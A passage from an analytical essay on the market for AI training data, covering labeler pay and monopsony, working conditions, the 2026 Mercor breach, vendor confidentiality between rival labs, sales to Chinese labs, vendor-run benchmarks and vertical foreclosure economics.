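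Later research is mixed. In *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, Kingsley, Gray and Suri describe the weak link between pay and quality as a recurring finding, but Douglas and colleagues cite a study by Litman and colleagues in which higher pay improved the data from American and Indian workers.

These experiments mostly tested the effect of paying the same kind of people a few cents more. For an AI lab, higher pay matters mainly because it attracts different people. A cardiologist won't write rubrics for $20 an hour, and the people who accept that rate, however conscientious, lack a cardiologist's expertise.

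### Who has power over pay

If labelers have few good alternatives, a vendor can pay them less than their work is worth. Economists call this monopsony power and measure it by the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when one employer raises pay by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity is infinite, because an employer that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose all its workers.

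*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the elasticity of labor supply on MTurk is around 0.1, which means that an employer who doubles the pay for a task attracts only about 7% more workers.

Their 2018 working paper draws on five earlier experiments, some by members of the same team, that varied pay at random. In three of them, the researchers first listed people interested in future work, then offered each person the same task at one of several rates, so that nobody could see the other offers. One experiment offered three groups of 600 people 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether a product review was positive. In the three groups, 357, 351 and 371 people accepted, so raising the pay by two thirds increased acceptance by only 4%. The other two experiments offered people who had already finished one task a random rate for more of the same, and the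 response was again weak. A separate analysis of over 600,000 batches of tasks on the platform gave an elasticity of about 0.08.

To see what this means for wages, take an employer who earns v from each task and pays w. Raising w attracts more workers but also costs more for those who would have come anyway. Profit is highest when

w / v = elasticity / (1 + elasticity)

| Elasticity | Pay as a share of what the work earns the employer |
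|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 91% |

Dube and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which separates attracting workers from keeping them, and estimate that MTurk workers get less than 20% of the value they produce. The estimate assumes that employers fully use their power to hold down pay. Many academics probably don't, since they pay what seems fair or what their university requires.

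MTurk had many employers, although a tenth of them posted over 98% of the tasks. Dube and colleagues think employers' power over pay came mainly from workers' varying tastes and the difficulty of comparing jobs. A worker could sort tasks by price but not by hourly earnings, because nobody knew in advance how long a task would take or whether the employer would reject the result. So each vendor could have a lot of power over pay even in a market with many vendors.

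The MTurk elasticity of 0.1 almost certainly doesn't apply to a lawyer who can work for Mercor, Surge and Handshake. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors. If their pay were its only cost and it set rates to maximize profit, the formula would imply an elasticity of about 2, twenty times as high. The true figure could be higher because Mercor also has to pay for recruiting and checking, or lower if it pays contractors more than the profit-maximizing rate so that it can grow quickly.

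Professionals aren't completely free to move, though. The highest-paying vendor advertises several times what the lowest-paying one does for similar work, and that gap would be hard to sustain if everyone could easily switch. Each vendor has its own entry test, and labelers can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours they will get. The job market is also weak. Dzieza reports that in August 2025, Handshake had 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications per posting.

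Concentration could raise or lower the quality of labels. Cutting pay tends to drive out the people with the best alternatives, who are often the experts a lab most wants. But labelers who can't find other work have more to lose if the vendor catches them skimming. Dube and colleagues mention a related argument, that monopsony in data markets can leave machine learning developers with samples that are too small and of poor quality.

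### Working conditions

Dzieza's interviews suggest that conditions often get worse as a project goes on. Nearly everyone he spoke to at Mercor described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. People who couldn't keep up lost their place to new recruits. Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer, enjoyed her first project, but it paused after two days and then ended without warning. A later project gave her the same amount of time for almost identical work, but she also had to make the model fail, and it paid $8 an hour less.

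Complaints about such treatment have reached the courts. Mercor's labelers are contractors, and companies aren't supposed to tell independent contractors when or how to work. Moneywise reports that some workers complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle", and that there are open cases over whether AI trainers really are contractors. These cases are separate from the lawsuits over Mercor's data breach. US employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and, in many jobs, to overtime, so a vendor that lost could owe a lot for hours people worked with the timer off.

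There is little evidence that these conditions harm the labels, and most of it is anecdotal. The clearest case is a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model couldn't handle. Mercor cut the time per task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She told Dzieza that after those cuts she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail. She had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, make it sound more human.

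Her story fits the idea that pressure encourages cheating, but one person's account can't show how common this is, and the requests she submitted may still have been good. Label quality could plausibly suffer in other ways too. Replacing experienced labelers with new ones loses what the experienced ones learned during calibration, and sudden cancellations make future work less valuable to labelers, which gives them less reason to be careful. A vendor could test all this by giving random groups of labelers different time limits and comparing their error rates, but none has published such a test.

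### The reports of spam at Scale AI

The best-known allegations of bad work at a major vendor concern Scale AI. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from Bulba, a Scale project for Google. According to AllMind's *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, a summary of the article, the documents describe widespread "spammy behavior" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and AI-generated text from unqualified contractors.

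Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before anything reached customers. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes the reply alongside Inc.'s suggestion that workers without the required credentials might have lowered the quality of Google's data.

Both accounts could be largely true. A vendor with good filters would catch, and so record, a lot of spam. The documents, as reported, show that many people submitted bad work, but not how much of it reached Google. Gibberish is the easiest kind of bad work to remove, while plausible AI-written answers are more likely to pass, and Google's own inspections could have missed them too.

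### Do large vendors do better?

Large vendors can afford better checks. A test that costs $1 million to develop adds $10 to the cost of each labeler if 100,000 people take it, but $1,000 if only 1,000 do. A vendor that follows the same person through twenty projects can also spot patterns that no single customer would see. CloudResearch used this advantage to vet MTurk's workers, combining data from thousands of academic researchers. In Gordon's comparison, platforms that recruit and manage their own participants gave better data than marketplaces on nearly every measure, and cost less once he counted only good responses. (Prolific is itself such a platform.)

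But a large vendor may not bother to check its workers. Amazon did little to screen MTurk workers even when much of academic psychology depended on them. Dube and colleagues suggest that Amazon's strong position may have let it neglect how the market worked. Researchers eventually moved to Prolific and CloudResearch, but bad data had been accumulating since at least 2015.

The leading AI labs are in a stronger position than those academics because they can measure whether a batch of data improves a model, and their orders are big enough that losing them would hurt a vendor. Even so, a test on a finished model may not reveal a slight bias in the labels or a few hundred answers copied from a chatbot. Huxiu also mentions unconfirmed reports that vendors sell machine-generated data with an expert's endorsement.

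Smaller buyers have much less leverage. Lambert had to threaten vendors to get what they had promised, which suggests that a customer with a $500,000 contract can't count on the same care as one spending $100 million. A small buyer's threat to leave also isn't very convincing if only two or three vendors can supply the experts it needs.

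## What happens when one vendor serves rival labs

A vendor needs to know what a lab wants before it can check whether labelers are delivering it, so better checking usually requires the lab to reveal more. The vendor may also be working for the lab's competitors. Dagher (2026) cites an industry count in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that puts four US companies' share of the market for specialized training data at more than 75%. A lab that insisted on a vendor with no rival customers would have few to choose from.

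### What a lab's orders reveal

Suppose a lab orders 5,000 tasks on personal tax returns, and six weeks later orders 2,000 more, all about people who inherit property abroad. From the orders alone, the vendor can guess that the lab's new model now handles ordinary returns, still gets foreign inheritances wrong, and may be meant for a tax product. Dagher describes this pattern of ordering as normal. Labs run experiments, find out what the model still can't do, and order more data to fill the gaps.

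A lab's request for training data can reveal a lot to vendors, even if the lab never places an order. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the Chinese company Tencent prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Vendors who saw the request learned something about Tencent's plans, as did readers of the newsletter.

| What the vendor sees | What a rival could do with it |
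|---|---|
| Answers from an unreleased model | Judge how good the model is and roughly when it will come out |
| Guidelines for labelers | Copy the lab's decisions about tone, refusals and difficult cases |
| Repeat orders on one subject | Find the model's weak spots |
| Orders in a new field | Guess which products the lab is planning |
| Rubrics and practice environments | Train its own model on them |
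| Prices, volumes and deadlines | Outbid the lab for the same experts |

The details a vendor learns about a lab's training are what competition lawyers call competitively sensitive information. Rubrics and environments are probably the most directly useful to a rival, because they work with almost any model. Comparisons are less useful, because the answers being compared come from another lab's model. Guidelines may run to only a few pages, but they can sum up months of trial and error. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) makes the similar point that a competitor can replicate a dataset more easily than a training method.

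Some leaks might make models safer. If one lab has worked out how a chatbot should talk to a suicidal user, copying its guidelines would benefit other labs' users. But the guidelines could help someone who wants to get around the safeguards, because they describe the cases the lab found hard. A lab that worries about leaks will also tell its vendor less, which leaves labelers guessing what a task is for.

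### How vendors keep customers apart

Vendors promise to keep customers' material secret, and they require the same promise from labelers. A lab will struggle to enforce these promises because it may never notice a leak. For example, a rival's model could suddenly get better at tax law because the rival saw the lab's rubrics or because it hired good tax lawyers.

Code names hide the customer from labelers, though not always well. Mercor called one project Musen, but the people on it were analyzing videos from platforms such as Instagram and Facebook, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. That made the customer easy to guess, and Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* named it as Meta. When a code name does hide the customer, a labeler can't tell that this month's project and last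 month's are for competitors, and so can't take extra care to keep them apart.

A vendor can also give each customer its own team and restrict who opens which files, but this means trusting a few people heavily. Forbes reports that Mercor's lead manager for Anthropic recruited two relatives as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. The scheme was discovered when someone noticed that Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic. Mercor says it recovered the money and that no customer lost any. This was fraud rather than a leak, but Forbes's sources said Anthropic didn't know about it, and a customer that doesn't hear about fraud on its own account may not hear about a misdirected file either.

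A lab can buy exclusivity for data it especially wants to keep from rivals. Dagher reports that exclusive practice environments cost four to five times as much as nonexclusive ones. If extra copies cost the vendor almost nothing, one exclusive sale at that price earns it as much as four or five ordinary sales. Dagher also quotes figures from the research group Epoch AI, according to which a realistic copy of a Slack-style workplace costs around $300,000. If that is the nonexclusive price, exclusivity would cost a lab another $900,000 to $1.2 million.

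Labs that don't pay extra may end up training on the same material as their rivals. EconoTimes cites reports by the newsletter ChinaTalk that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and by Forbes that some standardized datasets are available to several buyers. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data reliably made systems' failures more alike. A flawed rubric in a ready-made dataset could therefore affect several labs more directly than a shared labeler pool would.

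Exclusivity covers only the product. It can't make a project manager forget which kinds of task worked for the last customer.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers put several labs' secrets at risk without breaking into any of the labs. According to The Next Web, a group called TeamPCP obtained the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer through an earlier attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On March 27, TeamPCP used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which sent the attackers passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them.

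The poisoned versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, or an average of about 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older, safe versions. Even so, Mercor later described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack.

On March 30 an extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. The asking price was allegedly $1 million for nonexclusive use, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. That was less than Mercor was then paying its contractors each day, which was more than $1.5 million.

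Some accounts of the breach mix up what Mercor confirmed with what the hackers claimed. The Next Web, for example, wrote that Mercor itself had found about four terabytes exposed. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) attributes the figure to Lapsus$ and notes that Mercor didn't answer questions about the gang's claims.

| Point | Basis in spring 2026 |
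|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor confirmed it |
| Lapsus$ had Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI | Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to be genuine |
| Lapsus$ had about four terabytes, including source code and database records | Lapsus$ claimed it |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft | A class action complaint alleged it |
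| Lapsus$ got in through LiteLLM | The same complaint alleged it, and security researchers thought the two groups were working together |
| The haul included training data made for several labs | Unconfirmed reports |

ajing (2026), a blogger drawing on public reports about the stolen files, describes 84 workspaces containing training data, rubrics and preference labels for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. But Kannegieter considers it unclear how much of the stolen material was labeled data or information about the labs' methods.

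The size of the haul, four terabytes, is a poor guide to this. Nearly three quarters of it was video interviews and identity documents, according to The Next Web's breakdown. Text takes up far less space. If a rubric is 5 kilobytes long, 100,000 rubrics would fill half a gigabyte, or 0.0125% of the total, but at $1,000 each they would have cost $100 million in labor.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and gave no public explanation. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. The responses may have differed because the labs had different amounts at stake, or because some were less able to do without Mercor. Pausing is disruptive for a lab in the middle of a preference contract, because its model keeps changing while it looks for another supplier.

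Mercor's contractors sued almost immediately. On April 1, a resident of Hawaii filed a class action in federal court in California, accusing Mercor of poor security and of failing to monitor the software it used. Kannegieter mentions that more class actions are being prepared. These cases concern Social Security numbers and other personal data, so even a large award to the contractors would not compensate a lab whose guidelines had leaked.

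Meta had still not returned to Mercor by July, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). The breach does not seem to have done Mercor much lasting harm, though. Its valuation doubled from $10 billion in October 2025 to $20 billion in its next funding round, when it raised $750 million (TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*). Investors may have concluded that little of value had leaked, and may also have thought that the labs had no better vendor to switch to.

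If all vendors are equally likely to be breached, sharing one doesn't change the expected number of labs hit, but it makes it more likely that all of them are hit in the same year. Suppose there are five labs, and each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If each lab has its own vendor, the expected number of labs hit per year is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If all five use the same vendor, the expected number is still 0.25, but a single breach hits every lab. The chance that all five lose their secrets in the same year rises from about one in three million (0.05⁵) to one in twenty.

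Using several vendors does not solve this problem. A lab with two vendors has a 9.75% chance that at least one of them suffers a breach, although each would hold only part of its data. Breaches at different vendors aren't independent, because the vendors may use the same software, just as thousands of companies used LiteLLM. A large vendor can afford better security than a small one, but it is a more tempting target.

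A leak that affects all the leading labs equally might do little to change their standing relative to one another. It would mainly benefit competitors who had paid for none of the data.

Someone who could alter a vendor's labels might affect what several labs' models learn, so vendors have to protect the data from tampering as well as theft.

### Leaks through staff and shared documents

A vendor's carelessness can also expose several rival labs' secrets, without any hacking. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and some of the Google material described weaknesses in its Bard chatbot that labelers were supposed to help fix. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

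In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former employee who had moved there, alleging that the employee took more than 100 confidential documents about customers and tried to win one of Scale's largest customers for Mercor. Surya Midha, one of Mercor's founders, replied that the employee had old files in a personal Google Drive, but that Mercor had not looked at them and did not want Scale's trade secrets. The complaint and the reply don't establish whether Mercor gained anything from the files, but they show how much one departing account manager can know about a vendor's customers, who have no say in where that person works next.

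Such moves are common and can be very well paid. In February 2026, Mercor offered staff at its competitor micro1 signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). People also move from labs to vendors. Shaun VanWeelden, who ran human data operations at OpenAI, became a managing director at Mercor (YesPress' *Brendan Foody, CEO and Co-Founder of Mercor*). There is no suggestion that VanWeelden disclosed anything confidential. But someone who has run a lab's data buying knows what the lab tried and what failed, and a vendor can use such general lessons for all its customers.

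Labs have changed vendors over the risk of sharing one with a rival, as some of Scale's customers did after Meta bought a stake in the company. Buteau writes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that neutrality is now part of what vendors sell.

### Sales to Chinese labs

US vendors also sell to Chinese labs. In August 2026, Forbes published an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US vendors. The estimate is third-hand, since Forbes got it from two data-labeling entrepreneurs who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

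The known revenue of individual vendors from Chinese labs accounts for only a small part of the estimated $500 million. Roko's Basilisk puts Chinese labs' share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%, or roughly $25–30 million a year. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Together that is about 15% of the total, so Surge, Turing and others would have to earn more than $400 million a year from Chinese labs, an amount equal to about 30% of Surge's reported 2025 revenue. That is possible, but the estimate could also be too high.

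In November, ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with Chinese labs, though the strength of the evidence varied. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major part in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, objects that some of the US vendors supplying data to Chinese AI companies also work for the Pentagon. In King (2026), *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, he accuses them of helping companies with ties to the Chinese military and argues that they should have to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. The article names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, none of which responded to a request for comment.

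The vendors began arguing about it in public in December 2026, when a founder of Scale AI and Ali Ansari, the head of micro1, criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, confirmed that it had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His figure is lower than the earlier 2%, but Mercor has grown quickly and the two may refer to different periods. Both critics have ties to Mercor's competitors. One competitor had sued Mercor, and Mercor had tried to hire staff away from the other. Those ties are a reason to look at exactly what the critics accuse Mercor of, though they don't make the critics wrong.

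The argument tends to blur three kinds of sale:

| What the vendor sells | Example | Risk to its other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Lawyers write new rubrics for a Chinese lab | Indirect: staff may reuse what they learned on other projects |
| Ready-made data | Several labs buy the same simulated office | Small, if the vendor built it without any customer's confidential material |
| Another customer's data | A Chinese lab buys rubrics that a US lab commissioned for itself | Direct: the US lab has paid for its rival's training |

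Reselling a customer's own data would normally be a serious breach of trust, and probably of contract. The reports about Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai describe sales of environments, which could be legitimate ready-made products. They don't establish that a vendor passed on anything that OpenAI or Anthropic had commissioned for itself. Commissioned and ready-made work can be hard to tell apart, though. If a vendor builds a simulated bank for one lab, then changes the names and rewrites half the tasks for another, the contract may not make clear whose work it is selling.

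McCaul has a different concern, that even an ordinary sale of labor could help a Chinese lab catch up. Dagher shares this concern and points out that virtually no US law covers such sales. Existing Justice Department rules prohibit or restrict bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but they exclude data that doesn't relate to an individual, which includes most training data. Dagher proposes extending the rules so that vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers and, before any other sale, would have to establish who owned the customer and what the data would train.

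One objection is that data is easy to copy and hard to stop at a border. Dagher replies that vendors are easier to supervise than a company with millions of users because they have only a handful of large customers, and that whistleblower rewards would work well in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors. On this view, raising the cost of Chinese progress would be worthwhile even if some data got through.

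It is also unclear how much Chinese labs need American vendors. Dagher quotes Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But newcomers such as UniPat are raising large sums, and a ban would send them customers. A ban would also do nothing to stop leaks between American labs. A vendor that reused OpenAI's rubrics for Anthropic would be as much of a problem for OpenAI as one that reused them for Alibaba.

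### Vendors that also write the tests

Some vendors publish tests that rank the models they help to train. Scale runs leaderboards that compare different labs' models. In January 2026 Mercor launched APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks. The testing and training businesses overlap a lot, since Mercor's professionals write evaluations and rubrics for both (Fortune, 2025).

Vendors are well placed to write good tests. Dagher reports that for one recent set, Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, each spend five to ten days building simulated firms. If they worked eight hours a day at $100 an hour, their time alone would have cost between $1 million and $2 million, more than most universities could pay for a benchmark.

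A vendor that also tests models has conflicting interests in the results. It benefits when its customers' models score well, because that makes its training data look effective. It also benefits when models in general score badly, because that gives labs a reason to buy more training data. For example, low scores on a difficult test of consulting work give every lab a reason to hire more consultants, whom Mercor can supply.

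No published evidence shows that Scale or Mercor has rigged a ranking. There is some evidence of a milder problem, from a guide that Mercor published in September 2026. Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from Alibaba. According to EconoTimes, its score on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. (EconoTimes doesn't name the benchmark, but the number of tasks matches APEX-Agents.)

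That is an increase from about 77 tasks to 131, far too large to be due to chance. The model may have become better at professional work in general, or it may have picked up how Mercor's experts set tasks and what they like to see in an answer. The gain of 11 points is within the range that Geva and colleagues saw when their model trained on a writer's other examples, though that model was much smaller and answered short questions. To separate the two explanations, someone could compare the model's scores before and after training on a test made by a vendor unconnected to Mercor. If the gain were just as large, the model would have become better at the work in general.

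If part of the gain comes from familiarity, a benchmark by Mercor would favor labs that buy from Mercor over labs that buy from Surge, even if everyone was honest and the test questions stayed secret. A lab could then improve its ranking by changing vendors.

For safety, the more serious risk is that the same people write the training data and the test. Suppose a vendor's experts all overlook a particular kind of dangerous medical advice. They won't write training examples or test questions about it. The model would pass, and every lab that used the vendor for both jobs would get the same false reassurance.

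## How owning a supplier can shut out rivals

A vendor that serves several labs normally wants to keep them all as customers. That can change if one of the labs buys all or part of the vendor (a vertical acquisition). The new owner still earns money when the vendor sells good data to a rival, but it may earn more if the rival's models fall behind. Economists call it input foreclosure when a firm denies rivals a supply they need or worsens its price, quality or timing.

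Competition authorities assess whether such a deal would make the merged firm able to harm its rivals, whether the firm would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer, rather than just one competitor. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), the April draft of its new merger guidelines, requires all three conditions to be met.

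The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 5*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, addresses much the same issues with four factors: whether rivals have good substitutes for the supplier's product, how much they need it, how much they matter to competition, and how closely the merged firm competes with them.

In human feedback data, whether a lab that buys a vendor can shut out rivals depends mostly on the other vendors. A rival that loses access to the purchased vendor can turn to Surge or Mercor, if they have enough qualified people free. The new owner may also free up labelers at its former suppliers by moving its own orders to the vendor it bought, a possibility the European Commission takes into account. Whether shutting out a rival harms users depends on the other labs. If five of them have equally good models, weakening a sixth may not do users much harm.

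### Refusing, overcharging, degrading and delaying

A vendor does not have to refuse an order to hurt a lab. Its owner could choose among several methods, some of which are hard to detect:

| Method | Example | Would the rival lab notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The vendor ends the contract | Yes, at once |
| Higher price | A comparison costs $12 instead of $10 | Yes, but experts may simply have become scarcer |
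| Lower quality | The project gets the newest labelers and fewer checks | Perhaps only when the model fails to improve |
| Delay | Each weekly batch arrives three weeks late | Yes, but vendors are sometimes late anyway |
| Withheld improvements | The owner gets new practice environments first | Probably not |

Delay is especially harmful for preference data, which quickly goes out of date, and three weeks is half the length of a typical contract.

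Of the ways a supplier could disadvantage its owner's rivals, lowering data quality matters most for alignment. A lab would notice if it received no data, but it may train its model on carelessly made safety labels without realizing it. There is no public evidence that a data vendor has deliberately supplied poor labels, but this would be hard to prove because labs have difficulty judging label quality.

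The European Commission gives little weight to the argument that the risk to a vendor's reputation could deter it from treating customers badly, unless verifiable evidence supports the argument. It points out that quietly degrading the service to a few customers harms a vendor's reputation less than openly refusing to supply them.

### The argument that a monopolist gains nothing

In the mid-20th century, US courts often assumed that a company with a monopoly in one market could extend it to a neighboring market by buying a customer or supplier. Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago thought this reasoning counted the same profit twice. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) traces their criticism from a 1957 article by Ward Bowman to books by Richard Posner and Robert Bork in the 1970s.

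Suppose only one vendor can supply the data for a medical chatbot. The most profitable price is $100 per user, and the labs' other costs are $60 per user. If the labs compete fiercely, they keep no profit, so the vendor can charge them $40 per user and collect the whole monopoly profit. Buying a lab would not make users willing to pay more. According to the Chicago argument, a vendor that buys one anyway probably expects to work more efficiently.

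Such a merger can even lower prices. Suppose one vendor supplies one lab, the lab needs one unit of data for each unit of service it sells, and neither has any other costs. Demand for the service is

price = 12 − quantity

When the vendor and the lab are separate companies, each adds its own markup. The vendor maximizes its profit by charging the lab $6 per unit. The lab then maximizes its own by charging customers $9 and selling 3 units, so the vendor earns $18 and the lab $9. A merged company would charge $6, sell 6 units and earn $36. Customers would pay a third less per unit, and total profit would be a third higher. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalization.

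Before crediting this benefit, US agencies ask whether the merged firm would make more of its own input, whether a contract could achieve the same saving, and whether the firm would want to cut its price if that reduced its sales of the input to rivals. CTA, a technology industry association, objects that the 2023 guidelines make such benefits so hard to prove that many mergers will never get proper credit for them.

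The saving is probably smaller for feedback data than for most inputs. A lab pays for comparisons when it trains a model, not each time someone uses the chatbot, so cheaper data doesn't directly reduce the cost of serving another customer. The lab might buy more or better data instead, which would also benefit users.

### When foreclosure can pay

The Chicago argument assumes that the supplier can already collect the full monopoly profit. Later economists looked for cases where it cannot, or where a company has another reason to hurt its rivals.

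In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a company can gain by making its competitors less efficient, even if they stay in business. Rivals with higher costs charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its own price or win customers. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the company to sell at a loss for years. The tactic can be profitable even if it raises the company's own costs, provided the market price rises by more. For example, if a lab's tactic costs it $1 per user and lets it charge $3 more, it gains $2 on each user it keeps.

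Seven years later, Salop, Janusz Ordover and Garth Saloner applied the idea to mergers in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*. Their model has two suppliers and two customers, which here could be two data vendors and two labs, A and B. The vendors are equally good and compete until neither makes a profit. Lab A then buys one vendor and stops it from selling to lab B. The other vendor is now B's only source, so it raises its price. B's costs go up, and A gains customers. A gives up very little, because its vendor was making no profit on sales to B.

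This result depends on two conditions. First, A has to stick to its refusal. Once the independent vendor raises its price, A's vendor could make money by undercutting it, and critics of the model doubted that A would resist. Second, B must not buy the independent vendor in response. To prevent that, A may have to keep selling to B on terms that hurt B, but not enough to make a second merger worthwhile. A third or fourth independent vendor would also weaken the result, because the remaining vendors would still compete for B's orders. Labs can choose among several expert vendors, so this model fits them poorly unless only one or two vendors can do a particular job.

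Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007), describe a different motive that applies even to a monopoly supplier. The example here keeps the same demand as before but has one vendor and two competing labs. The vendor offers each lab a fixed quantity for a fixed sum, and neither lab can see the other's contract.

The vendor would like to sell each lab 3 units for $18. The labs would then sell 6 units in total at $6 each, and the vendor would collect the full $36. But once lab A has signed, the vendor can do better by secretly selling B 4.5 units instead of 3. The market price falls to $4.50, which makes B's units worth $20.25 and A's only $13.50. A anticipates this, so it refuses to pay $18. The vendor ends up selling 4 units to each lab. The market price is $4, and the vendor earns $32.

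If the vendor merges with lab A, it no longer has a reason to undercut A. It can stop supplying B, sell 6 units through A at $6 each, and earn $36. The merger therefore raises the price from $4 to $6 when there are two labs, whereas with one lab it would have cut the price from $9 to $6. In Rey and Tirole's account, foreclosure restores a monopoly profit that the supplier could not otherwise protect, rather than creating a second one. Foreclosure works only if B has no comparable source of data.

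Barnett also accepts a narrower version of the concern. If a merged firm cuts off independent suppliers or customers, a newcomer may have to enter both markets at once, which costs more. Barnett adds that this harms consumers only if the excluded company is at least as efficient as the one excluding it. A new AI lab, for example, might have to build its own network of experts before it could train a competitive model.

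### Working out whether it pays

To test whether the owner would profit from cutting off a rival, authorities compare what it would gain in its own market with what it would lose through the supplier. The gain depends on two rates that the European Commission uses. The departure rate is the share of the rival's customers who leave because of the foreclosure. The diversion ratio is the share of those customers who go to the owner. Foreclosure pays if

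rival's revenue × departure rate × diversion ratio × owner's margin > owner's share of the supplier × supplier's lost profit

Suppose a lab has a $200 million data contract, the amount Google had planned to spend with Scale in 2025. If the vendor's margin is 40%, cutting the lab off would cost the vendor $80 million. The 40% is an assumption; at Mercor's gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, the loss would be $66 million. A sole owner of the vendor would bear all of the $80 million loss, while a 49% owner would bear about $39 million.

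Suppose the rival earns $10 billion a year from its models, a fifth of the customers who leave go to the owner, and the owner keeps half of what they pay as profit. For every 1% of its revenue, or $100 million, that the rival loses, the owner gains $20 million in revenue and $10 million in profit. To break even, a full owner would therefore need the rival to lose 8% of its revenue, while a 49% owner would need it to lose only 3.9%.

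Either figure might be far too high for a lab that can switch vendors within weeks. If the lab's customers never notice a difference, the departure rate is zero and the owner loses money. But if experts are scarce and the lab releases its next model three months late, a departure rate of 4% doesn't seem impossible. Nobody has published an estimate for AI labs.

The vendor's loss may also be smaller than $80 million. If it can sell half of the freed capacity to other customers at the same margin, the loss falls to $40 million and a 49% owner needs a departure rate of only 2%. This is easier for suppliers whose product has several uses. For example, lawyers who were writing rubrics for a rival lab could write them for the owner or for a bank.

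Making a rival's data slightly worse or more expensive, known as partial foreclosure, can be profitable even when cutting the rival off completely is not. The vendor keeps the contract, and its owner gains from a weaker rival. With the numbers above, the owner gains 10 cents for every dollar of revenue the rival loses, which gives it some reason to do this.

The calculation covers only one year's profits, but the owner may care more about the future. A lab might accept a loss now to stop a rival from catching up, or to be first with a new kind of product. The European Commission calls these dynamic incentives and is prepared to consider them even when the one-year calculation shows a loss. That is sensible in a fast-moving industry, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any loss can look worthwhile if the imagined future profits are large enough.

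### Owning only part of the supplier

A 49% owner bears less than half the cost of foreclosure but keeps the entire gain in its own business. The other shareholders bear the remaining $41 million and get nothing. In theory, a partial owner therefore has a stronger reason to foreclose than a full owner does.

Whether it can is another matter. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop separate financial interest, the right to a share of a company's profits, from corporate control, the power to make its decisions. They wrote mainly about stakes in competitors, but the distinction works for suppliers too:

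| Owner's position | Owner's share of the vendor's loss | Departure rate needed to break even | Who decides whether to foreclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the vendor | $80 million | 8% | The owner |
| 49%, with control | $39 million | 3.9% | The owner |
| 49%, without control | $39 million | 3.9%, if the vendor cooperates | The vendor's managers |

The case in the middle row is the most worrying, because the owner can make other people pay for most of its strategy. In the last row, the vendor's managers would have to give up $80 million of profit to help one shareholder, and the other shareholders could object or sue.

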